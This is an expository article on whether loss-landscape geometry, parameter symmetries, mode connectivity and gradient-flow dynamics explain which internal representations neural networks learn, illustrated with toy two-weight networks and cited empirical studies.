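# Does the geometry of the loss landscape explain which representations gradient descent finds?

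## What is a solution set, and what would it mean for its shape to explain a representation?

The loss landscape of a neural network is the surface formed by plotting the network's error on its training data against its adjustable parameters. Training moves downhill on this surface. In a large network, the lowest region usually contains very many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, or nearly so. These settings can differ in what the network computes between input and output. Researchers in deep learning theory therefore ask whether the shape of this region explains the internal representations that training produces. By shape they mean how steeply its sides rise, in how many directions it extends, and which symmetries it has.

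### Basic terms

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, usually adds a constant vector, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate, such as the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of the matrices and vectors are the parameters, or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to *Math for AI Safety*, Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians. We write θ for all the parameters together and f_θ for the function they define.

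The loss is a number that says how badly the network fits its training examples. For n examples with inputs x_i and desired outputs y_i, it is usually an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where ℓ is the penalty on one example, such as the squared difference between the two outputs. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a few examples and is therefore noisy.

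The solution set consists of all parameter settings with the lowest possible training loss. Real training seldom reaches the exact minimum, so it is often more useful to allow a margin. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use all settings whose loss exceeds that of a given trained network by less than some small ε. They study the set instead of a single setting because the properties of a single setting may be arbitrary and have no bearing on what the network does.

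A network's hidden layers lie between its input and output, and each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. An input's hidden activations are the values the neurons take on it, and the activations across a set of inputs make up the layer's representation. To compare representations, researchers often use the representational similarity matrix, the table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Suppose inputs A, B and C produce the activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) in a layer of two neurons. The inner product is 1 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. By this measure, B is similar to both A and C, but A and C are not similar to each other. Swapping the two neurons, or rotating all the activations together, does not change the table. Many measures of representational similarity can be computed from this table alone, as Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026)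 note in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*.

A mechanism, finally, is the computation by which a network turns inputs into outputs. Two networks with equal outputs need not share one.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity: f(x) = b·a·x. The weight a carries the input to the hidden neuron, and b carries the neuron's activation to the output. Give the network a single training example, input 1 with desired output 1, and use squared error:

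L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss is zero exactly when ab = 1, so the solution set is a hyperbola. On one branch both weights are positive, and on the other both are negative. Every point on it computes the same function, f(x) = x, for all inputs. But the hidden activation on the training input is a, which can be any number except zero. (The gradient also vanishes at the origin, where the loss is 1. That point is a saddle: the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign.)

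The steepness of the valley's sides can be read from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures. Here ∂²L/∂a² = 2b², ∂²L/∂b² = 2a², and the mixed derivative is 4ab − 2, which equals 2 on the curve. The determinant there is 4a²b² − 4 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, in the direction (a, −b) along the curve. The other eigenvalue must then equal the trace, 2(a² + b²), and is the curvature in the direction (b, a), straight across the valley. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) derives the general formula for a chain of any number of single weights. For two weights with product 1, it gives 2(1/a² + 1/b²), which equals 2(a² + b²).

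| a | b | Output for x = 1 | Hidden activation | Similarity matrix (one entry, a²) | Curvature across the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | about 32.1 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | about 32.1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Starting from (1, 1), a step of length 0.1 across the curve raises the loss to about 0.021. The same step from (4, 1/4) raises it to about 0.161. Since a² + b² is never smaller than 2ab = 2, no solution has a curvature below 4, and only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a curvature of exactly 4. These two flattest solutions have the same similarity matrix. Above that minimum, curvature no longer determines the similarity matrix. For example, (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) have the same curvature, but their similarity matrices differ by a factor of 256.

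Flatness narrows down the solutions even less when the model multiplies matrices rather than single weights. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) gives an exact expression for the largest curvature of the loss at any minimum of such a model. With two matrices, the flattest solutions must balance the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector, but they need not balance the matrices in other ways.

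### Flat, degenerate and symmetric

These three words often stand in for one another, and they mean different things.

A parameter symmetry is a change of parameters that leaves the network's function, and so its loss, unchanged. In the two-weight network, multiplying a by any nonzero number c and dividing b by c is a symmetry. The symmetry orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that symmetries can reach from it. The orbit of (1, 1) in this network is the whole hyperbola. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, separate continuous symmetries from discrete ones. A continuous symmetry, such as rescaling by a positive c, generally turns a solution into a connected set of points with equal loss. A discrete symmetry, such as swapping two neurons together with their weights, only gives a copy of the solution at another point. A network could therefore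 have many symmetric solutions but no direction in which the loss stays constant.

A solution is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly. The points (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) lie on the same orbit and so represent the same function, but their sharpness differs eightfold. Flatness in this sense is therefore not a property of the function. In ReLU networks too, rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing any output, a caveat that Huang and Deng (2026) repeat in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

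One remedy is to treat all settings related by a symmetry (an orbit) as a single point and measure curvature on the smaller space that remains. Dong and Cheng (2026) develop this in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. In the two-weight network, this leaves only the product p = ab, with loss (p − 1)² and a curvature of 2 at every solution. This measures the function better, but a quantity that is the same everywhere on an orbit cannot explain why training reaches one representation on that orbit and not another. Gradient descent runs in the original coordinates, where the loss surface around (1, 1) differs from the one around (4, 1/4).

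A minimum is degenerate if there are directions along which the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than a quadratic. Every point of the hyperbola has exactly one such direction, so (4, 1/4) is sharp but only as degenerate as (1, 1). Unlike sharpness, degeneracy does not depend on the choice of units. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the older idea of flat minima from a notion based on the degrees of freedom associated with the zero eigenvalues, which does not change under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

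Symmetry explains much of the degeneracy, but not all of it. If we change the desired output of the two-weight network from 1 to 0, the loss becomes a²b² and the solutions are the two axes. The origin is the most degenerate solution, because every second derivative vanishes there. But rescaling doesn't move the origin, so its orbit is a single point and contributes no level direction. Dong and Cheng have to exclude dead neurons like this one and neurons that duplicate each other, among other cases, before symmetry explains every direction in which the function stays the same. To compare how degenerate such solutions are, theorists use the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It measures how fast the volume of nearby, almost equally good settings shrinks as the allowed extra loss goes to zero.

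### What depends on the answer

All solutions of the two-weight network behave identically, so which one training found matters only to someone who wants to know how the network works. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that carries the answer to a task. To test a set, they replaced its outputs with those from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. A single head was enough in one run, while five were needed in another. The two runs were 99% and 97% accurate, but an explanation of how the first network does the task would be wrong about the second.

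Which solution training finds matters more when solutions agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Levine recalls an agent that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had learned to move right, and it did not follow the coin when the coin was moved.

A toy version is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ stands for the position of the coin, x₂ for the end of the level, and the two always coincide in training. With both inputs at 1 and a desired output of 1, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 0) track the coin and the weights (0, 1) track the end of the level. Both have zero loss and curvatures 4 and 0, as does every other solution, so no measure of the landscape's local shape could favour either. Mulayoff and Michaeli observe that in deep linear networks whose training inputs leave some directions unexplored,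 minima with different functions can also have exactly the same landscape around them. Any bias between such solutions has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the starting weights.

In larger networks the disagreement can be drastic. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on test sentences like those in the training data, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor"). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented the same pattern in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and other applications.

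Geometry may have something to do with it. Juneja and colleagues later grouped the 100 BERT models by whether a path of low loss connects them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that this gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by success on one type of misleading sentence. Models that relied on syntax were in one basin, and models that relied on shared words were in another. A model's mechanism is therefore associated with its location in the landscape, but this doesn't show whether the shape of either basin helped send a particular run there.

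### Three strengths of "explain"

The claim that geometry explains representations can mean at least three things, and it is easy to treat evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

On the weakest reading, geometry limits which representations are possible. The curve ab = 1 rules out only a hidden activation of zero. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full solution set of two-layer linear networks and found that it permits almost arbitrary hidden activations. In one solution they chose, the plotted activations trace the outline of an elephant, yet the outputs are still correct. Nonlinear networks have less freedom, but still a lot. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

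A stronger claim is that geometry ranks the possible representations. In the two-weight network, curvature and the sum of squared weights, a² + b², both rank a = 1 and a = −1 first, because the curvature is twice the sum. Degeneracy ranks all the solutions equally. A ranking can be very informative. Braun and colleagues proved that among the solutions of their linear networks, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all share a single similarity matrix, which the training data completely determine. But a ranking explains nothing about trained networks unless training tends to find the higher-ranked solutions. Bayesian learning weighs all parameter settings by their prior plausibility and their fit to the data, and a theorem shows that as the data grow, the most degenerate of the equally good solutions take an increasing share of the weight. According to Levine, whether gradient descent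 also favors these solutions is a central open question.

The strongest claim is that geometry determines which representation a run will reach. This would mean that one can predict the representation from the landscape, and that changing the landscape would change the representation. The two-weight example, as it stands, does not meet this standard. The gradient is zero at both (4, 1/4) and (1, 1), and one cannot predict from the curve alone where a run will stop.

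A network's training history can also affect its representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and were then trained for 10,000 more updates under the same conditions. Their average accuracies ended close together, at 98.6% and 98.5%, but a score measuring the trace of history in two hidden layers stayed clearly above zero. The paired networks still disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, so they had not learned the same function, and some of the difference in their representations may reflect this difference in function.

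A feature can also predict a model's behavior without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: check that opening and closing brackets are equal in number, or check that they nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they differed on strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. Attention heads that tracked the nesting were a good predictor of which models would apply the nesting rule to these new strings. But when the researchers disabled heads, some types turned out to have been working against the rule they predicted. Flatness or degeneracy could likewise accompany a representation without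 producing it, if a third factor such as the step size caused both. To test whether the geometry is a cause, an experimenter has to change it while holding the rest of training fixed.

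## How many parameter settings compute the same function, and do separate training runs reach the same ones?

Much of a solution set is redundant, because billions of parameter settings, or a continuum of them, can compute the same function. The remaining settings compute different functions that agree on the training data.

### The symmetries, one by one

Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer of h neurons:

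f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ σ(bᵢx + cᵢ).

Neuron i has an incoming weight bᵢ, a bias cᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and d is a constant. The nonlinear function σ could be ReLU or tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The changes below, catalogued by Zhao and colleagues and by Theiss and colleagues, leave f the same for every x.

| Change | Works for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neurons with all their weights | any σ | 2 tanh(x) + 3 tanh(5x) = 3 tanh(5x) + 2 tanh(x) |
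| Flip the signs of all a neuron's weights | tanh | 2 tanh(x) = −2 tanh(−x) |
| Multiply the incoming weight and bias by c > 0 and divide the outgoing weight by c | ReLU | 6 ReLU(x) = 2 ReLU(3x) |
| Split a neuron into copies | any σ | 6 tanh(x) = 2 tanh(x) + 4 tanh(x) |
| Add a neuron with zero outgoing weight | any σ | 0 · tanh(7x) = 0 |
| Add neurons that cancel | any σ | 5 tanh(2x) − 5 tanh(2x) = 0 |
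| Add a neuron that ignores the input, and correct d | any σ | d = (d − a tanh(c)) + a tanh(c) |
| Use the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z | ReLU | ReLU(x) = ReLU(−x) + ½ReLU(2x) − ½ReLU(−2x) |

Swaps and sign flips produce many separate copies of a solution. Ten tanh neurons can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and each order allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion settings compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) credits Sussmann with proving in 1992 that swaps and sign flips produce all the equivalent settings of a tanh network of this form, unless it contains a redundant neuron. A neuron is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero, or if its incoming weight and bias match another neuron's, either exactly or with both signs reversed.

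Besides neuron swaps and rescaling, ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries that depend on their particular weights. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is always negative, it always outputs zero, so small changes to its weights don't affect the function the network computes. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which wider networks were less likely to have hidden symmetries and deeper networks were more likely to have them.

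### What extra width adds

The two-weight network f(x) = b·a·x shows what a spare neuron can do. Its solutions, ab = 1, form two separate branches. No path of zero loss leads from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because a would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 1. Now add a second hidden neuron, so that f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and start it at a₂ = b₂ = 0. Five moves take the first neuron from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) without ever changing the output:

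1. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. This has no effect, because b₂ is zero.
2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1.
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1. This has no effect, because b₁ is now zero.
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering b₂ from 1 to 0.
5. Return a₂ to 0.

A similar move swaps two neurons in a nonlinear network. Farrugia-Roberts proved that if a tanh network with one hidden layer has a redundant neuron, all the settings that compute its function form a single connected set. If half the neurons can compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two of these settings. For networks with several layers, Zhao and colleagues report a 2021 result by Şimşek and colleagues that adding one neuron per layer joins all the permuted copies of a minimal network into one connected set.

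The loss landscape of a wide network also contains the critical points of narrower ones, where the gradient of the loss is zero and training can stall. This is called the embedding principle. If a narrow network is at a critical point, we can replace one neuron, with outgoing weight a, by two copies with outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The network still computes the same function, so its errors on the training examples don't change. For each copy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight equals the original neuron's, and the derivatives with respect to the incoming weight and bias equal the original ones times γ or 1 − γ. The original derivatives were all zero, so the new ones are zero for any γ, and one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of them in the wide one. A minimum of the narrow network may become a saddle in the wide one, and such saddles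 can act as stages of training.

Some ways of adding a neuron don't have this effect. A new neuron with zero outgoing weight and arbitrary incoming weights doesn't change the function, but its activation may correlate with the network's remaining errors. If it does, moving the outgoing weight slightly in the right direction lowers the loss.

### How many dimensions a solution set has

When data are scarce, most of the solution set's dimensions come from having too few equations to determine the parameters, rather than from symmetry. Each training example with a single-number target imposes one equation, f_θ(xᵢ) = yᵢ. With p parameters and n < p such examples, the solution set typically has dimension p − n. Cooper proved this for overparameterized networks in 2018. The two-weight network has two parameters and one example, and its solutions form a curve, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

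The ten-neuron tanh network above has 31 parameters. If it can fit five examples exactly, its solution set will typically have 26 dimensions. None of these come from symmetry as long as no neuron is redundant, because the 3.7 billion equivalent settings are isolated points. Moving in any of the 26 directions therefore changes the function somewhere away from the five training inputs. With ReLU neurons, ten of the 26 dimensions would come from rescaling. More training data would remove some of the other 16 but none of those ten. So you can't tell from the number of flat directions how many different functions a solution set contains.

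### Are separately trained networks connected?

Separate training runs can reach different functions, even in tiny networks. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starts reached six distinct solutions, which fell into two families computing different functions. A network of this size can compute either ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) or ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for example. Both are right on all four inputs, but at (½, ½) the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

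Researchers can't list the solutions of a large network this way, so they ask whether a path of low loss joins two trained networks. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss hardly rose, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. One way to find such a path is to draw a curve between the two networks that bends toward a third parameter setting, then train that setting to keep the loss low along the whole curve. Huang and Deng describe a later proof by Nguyen that in sufficiently overparameterized networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, all settings with loss below any given level form one connected set. A low-loss path always exists in such networks, so finding one gives no information about the particular pair it joins.

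A straight path is a stricter test. The loss barrier between networks A and B, which *BUMP* (2026) takes from Frankle and colleagues, is

max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss barely rises along the straight line between their weights. Even networks that compute the same function may not be linearly connected. In the two-weight network, the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2) passes through (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is about 0.32. Reordering neurons can have the same effect, because averaging the weights of two networks that hold the same neurons in different orders mixes neurons with unrelated roles.

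Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if two sufficiently wide networks are trained with SGD, some reordering of one network's neurons will very probably make the barrier between them small. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, and they reached zero barrier in some image classifiers. But *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method needed 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16, two standard image networks. Even after alignment, the averaged network's activations can vary too little from input to input. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts that Jordan and colleagues proposed rescaling the activations to correct this.

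*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a more direct test, which removes the symmetry by fixing part of each neuron's weights in advance, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. Separate networks trained this way connect linearly without alignment. This supports the idea that permutations cause barriers, although fixing weights may also change training in other ways.

Ito and colleagues then found that very wide networks can be averaged without alignment and lose little accuracy. At 32 times the usual width, averaging two ResNet-20s lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without reordering and 5.1 points with it, with large variation between pairs. Random reordering also lowered accuracy only slightly. The researchers had to multiply the averaged network's outputs by a constant to bring the loss barrier near zero as well.

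Ito and colleagues' explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two originals. In the example of the agent that could follow either the coin (x₁) or the end of the level (x₂), network A might compute ReLU(x₁) with its first neuron and leave the second at zero, while network B computes ReLU(x₂) with its second neuron and leaves the first at zero. Averaging their weights halves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which gives ¼ReLU(x₁) + ¼ReLU(x₂). This is the average of the two outputs, apart from a constant factor. The averaged network therefore keeps both mechanisms, even though they are different. Ito and colleagues found that this effect depends on weight matrices that use only a few of the available directions. It disappeared when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that encourages such matrices. So in very wide networks, a linear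 connection between two runs is poor evidence that they learned the same thing.

### Transformers

Transformers have continuous symmetries that reordering neurons cannot undo. Inside an attention head, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, so applying an invertible matrix to one and its inverse to the other leaves the result unchanged. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Each layer also adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream. In common designs, rotating this vector throughout the network and rotating the weights to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged.

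In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned small transformers using rotations as well as permutations. They chose these transformations by gradient descent on the loss of the networks between the two endpoints. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) let both endpoints move, also learned the transformations inside the attention heads, and used models with up to about seven billion parameters.

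| Networks | Barrier before alignment | Permutations only | Wider set of symmetries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 images | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | – | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia language models, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | – | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
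| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 3.74 | – | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo language models, 7 billion parameters | 8.10 | – | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

The language-model figures in Li and Shen's work probably overstate how well the networks connect. Li and Shen trained the transformations on text from WikiText and then measured the barrier on the same collection. The transformations cannot change what the endpoints compute, but they do change the networks in between. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity (a measure of error at predicting text) was about 13 at both ends but 9.7 a tenth of the way along, so the intermediate networks had evidently adapted to WikiText in a way the endpoints had not. On other tasks the merged networks did much worse than the originals. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a one-billion-parameter Pythia scored 83.9%, the merged model 64.4%, and a model merged without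 alignment 35.5%.

A barrier that remains after alignment is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a better alignment. Li and Shen proved that transforming both endpoints gives no more freedom than transforming one, but transforming both still cut the barrier for the 160-million-parameter pair from 0.27 to 0.18, because the search found a better alignment. The OLMo pair's barrier of 1.53 could therefore reflect a real difference between the two models or just a poor search.

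### Does a connection mean the same mechanism?

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this with networks deliberately trained to differ. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, and the box's position indicated the image's class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it relied on the picture. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box at random, leave both networks' performance intact.

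Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after permuting their neurons. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no straight path of low loss connects two solutions, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

The paper that proposed the conjecture notes that its converse is false. In the linear model of the coin game, a straight line of zero-loss solutions joins the weights that follow the coin to those that follow the end of the level. The conjecture is also hard to apply. A loss barrier remains between ResNet-20s of ordinary width after permutation, even when they were trained on the same data. We can't tell from the barrier alone whether the networks use different mechanisms or the search failed to find the right permutation.

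Lubana and colleagues also tried to change a network's mechanism by moving it to another part of the landscape. They took networks trained on images of which 60% contained the box, and trained them further on 2,500 images without it. After ordinary further training, the networks still relied on the box. Their accuracy was 23.6% when the box was in a random place, and 83.4% when the box was in the right place and the picture was random. A second method added two terms to the loss. One pushed the network away from its old solution until a barrier separated the two, and the other pulled together the representations of images with and without the box. This method raised the first accuracy to 73.4% and lowered the second to 8.75%. Both terms mattered, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier.

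In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers that nobody had engineered. They examined the 100 BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained others to recognize paraphrases or judge grammar. All the models for a task started from the same pretrained network, so differences in neuron order are an unlikely explanation for the barriers. For each pair of models, they computed the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between them, using ordinary validation data, and used it as a distance to group the models. A model's group predicted how it would handle misleading sentences far better than the sharpness of its solution did. The paraphrase models also split into groups that handled reordered words differently.

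More training did not generally merge the groups. Paraphrase models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger group, which handled reordered words better, but those well inside the smaller group became more separated from it. Mechanisms also varied within a group, and models closer to the boundary behaved a little more like those on the other side. The groups for the sentence task also differed in ordinary accuracy, so connectivity may partly reflect how well a model learned the task, not only which strategy it used.

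The two studies ran at about the same time, and Lubana and colleagues regard the BERT results as support for their conjecture from a different kind of data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* later examined at which layers the hidden features of the BERT groups diverge. It used the same 100 models, so it does not independently replicate the link between barriers and strategies.

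## Is the representation settled by the solution set or by the path to it?

In the two-weight network, the solution set leaves the hidden activation almost completely open, but the starting weights settle it. Under gradient flow on L(a, b) = (ab − 1)², the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a.

If we multiply the first equation by a and the second by b, the right-hand sides become equal. So a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² keeps its starting value, c, throughout training. Each run follows the curve a² − b² = c until it meets the solution curve ab = 1, which happens at a² = (c + √(c² + 4))/2. The sign of a + b never changes either, and it determines which branch of the solution curve the run reaches.

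| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) | Similarity matrix at the end (a²) | Curvature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.23 | 8.9 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.03 | (1.01, 0.99) | 1.02 | 4.0 |
| (0.1, 2) | −3.99 | (0.49, 2.06) | 0.24 | 8.9 |

The starting point and the slope of the landscape away from the solution curve determine these endpoints exactly.

### Conserved quantities

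The conservation law comes from the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a by a number slightly above 1 and dividing b by the same number moves the weights in the direction (a, −b). The loss is constant along that direction, so neither the gradient nor the motion of gradient flow has a component along it. This means a·da/dt − b·db/dt = 0. The left-hand side is half the rate of change of a² − b², so a² − b² stays constant.

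*Neural Mechanics* (2020) extends this argument to other continuous symmetries, by analogy with Noether's theorem in physics. If adding the same number to every weight in a group doesn't change the loss, gradient flow conserves the sum of those weights. If multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the loss, it conserves their sum of squares. For a ReLU neuron, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the loss, so gradient flow conserves the difference between the two sums of squares. Discrete symmetries, such as swapping neurons, give no conserved quantity of this kind.

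Linear networks conserve more quantities. For f(x) = UVᵀx with m hidden neurons, the whole m × m matrix VᵀV − UᵀU stays fixed, and because it is symmetric, it contains m(m + 1)/2 separate conserved quantities. Zhao and colleagues report that this model has no other independent conservation laws, but that for other architectures it is unknown whether the known symmetries account for every conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) derives conditions for a symmetry to correspond to a conservation law and applies them to several cases, including attention layers.

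A conserved quantity can also determine how a network behaves away from its training data. The loss of the coin model, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², stays the same if we add a number to w₁ and subtract it from w₂, so training conserves w₁ − w₂. Training from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), which gives the coin and the end of the level equal weight. Training from (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and the model mostly follows the coin.

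These laws are exact only for gradient flow. Finite steps and noise make the conserved quantities drift, so the starting point may matter less. *Learning the identity* (2026) found that, in simple models trained to copy their input, SGD divided the work between layers in much the same way from different starting points.

### Rich and lazy training

In the run from (2, 0.1), the hidden activation changed by only 3% and nearly all the learning happened in b, as in lazy training, where the hidden representation stays near its random start. In the run from (0.2, 0.1), the activation grew fivefold, as in rich training. Large initial weights tend to make training lazy, but the balance between layers matters too. The run from (0.1, 2) started with weights as large as the first run's, yet its activation grew almost fivefold.

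If both weights start small, c is close to zero whatever their exact values, and nearly every run ends close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two flattest solutions, which also have the smallest weights. Gradient flow from a small start therefore appears to minimize the size of the weights, although no term in the loss penalizes large ones. The weights end up balanced because they started almost balanced, but someone who saw only the endpoints could easily attribute this to flatness.

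### Learning one mode at a time

In larger linear networks, small initial weights also determine the order in which the representation forms. Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, exactly solved the training dynamics of the network f(x) = W₂W₁x. If the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training depends on the data only through the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each pairing a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs. A mode's singular value s measures the strength of the pairing.

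If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each mode behaves like a separate two-weight network whose target is s instead of 1:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the time scale. The product p = ab is the strength with which the network has learned the mode. By the product rule, τ dp/dt = (a² + b²)(s − p). From a balanced start, a = b, so a² + b² = 2p and

τ dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

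While a mode's strength p is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, where s is its final strength, so the network learns strong modes much sooner than weak ones. A mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/p₀ − 1), where p₀ is its starting strength. Take two modes with s = 4 and s = 1, both starting at 0.001, and let τ = 1. The first is half learned at time 1.04 and the second at 3.45. At time 2 the network has learned more than 99.9% of the first mode and about 5% of the second. The loss therefore plateaus, drops sharply, plateaus again and drops again.

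A model with a single layer of weights can compute the same linear functions and has the same best function, but each of its modes obeys τ dp/dt = s − p, so all modes reach half strength at the same time. The stages come from multiplying two layers together, which changes the landscape far from the solutions. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, notes that deep linear networks also reproduce several features of how children acquire concepts, including the progression from broad distinctions to finer ones.

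Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes that the weights start out aligned with the data. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) dropped this assumption in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. They started one layer at zero and the other at small random weights, and proved that learning has two phases in the limit of very small starting weights. First, the network's singular directions align with those of the data while the loss stays at its initial value. The singular values grow only much later, again from the largest down. If ρ is the scale of the squared starting weights, then by time t the network has learned the modes with singular values above about ln(1/ρ)/(2t). The directions the network will use may therefore form before the loss has fallen at all, so a flat loss curve is no evidence that the representation has stopped changing.

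### From saddle to saddle

During the plateaus, the weights lie near saddles. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) argues that the same process, movement from one saddle to the next, produces stages of learning in many kinds of network. By the embedding principle, a wide network shares critical points with narrower ones, and the paper finds routes between these points.

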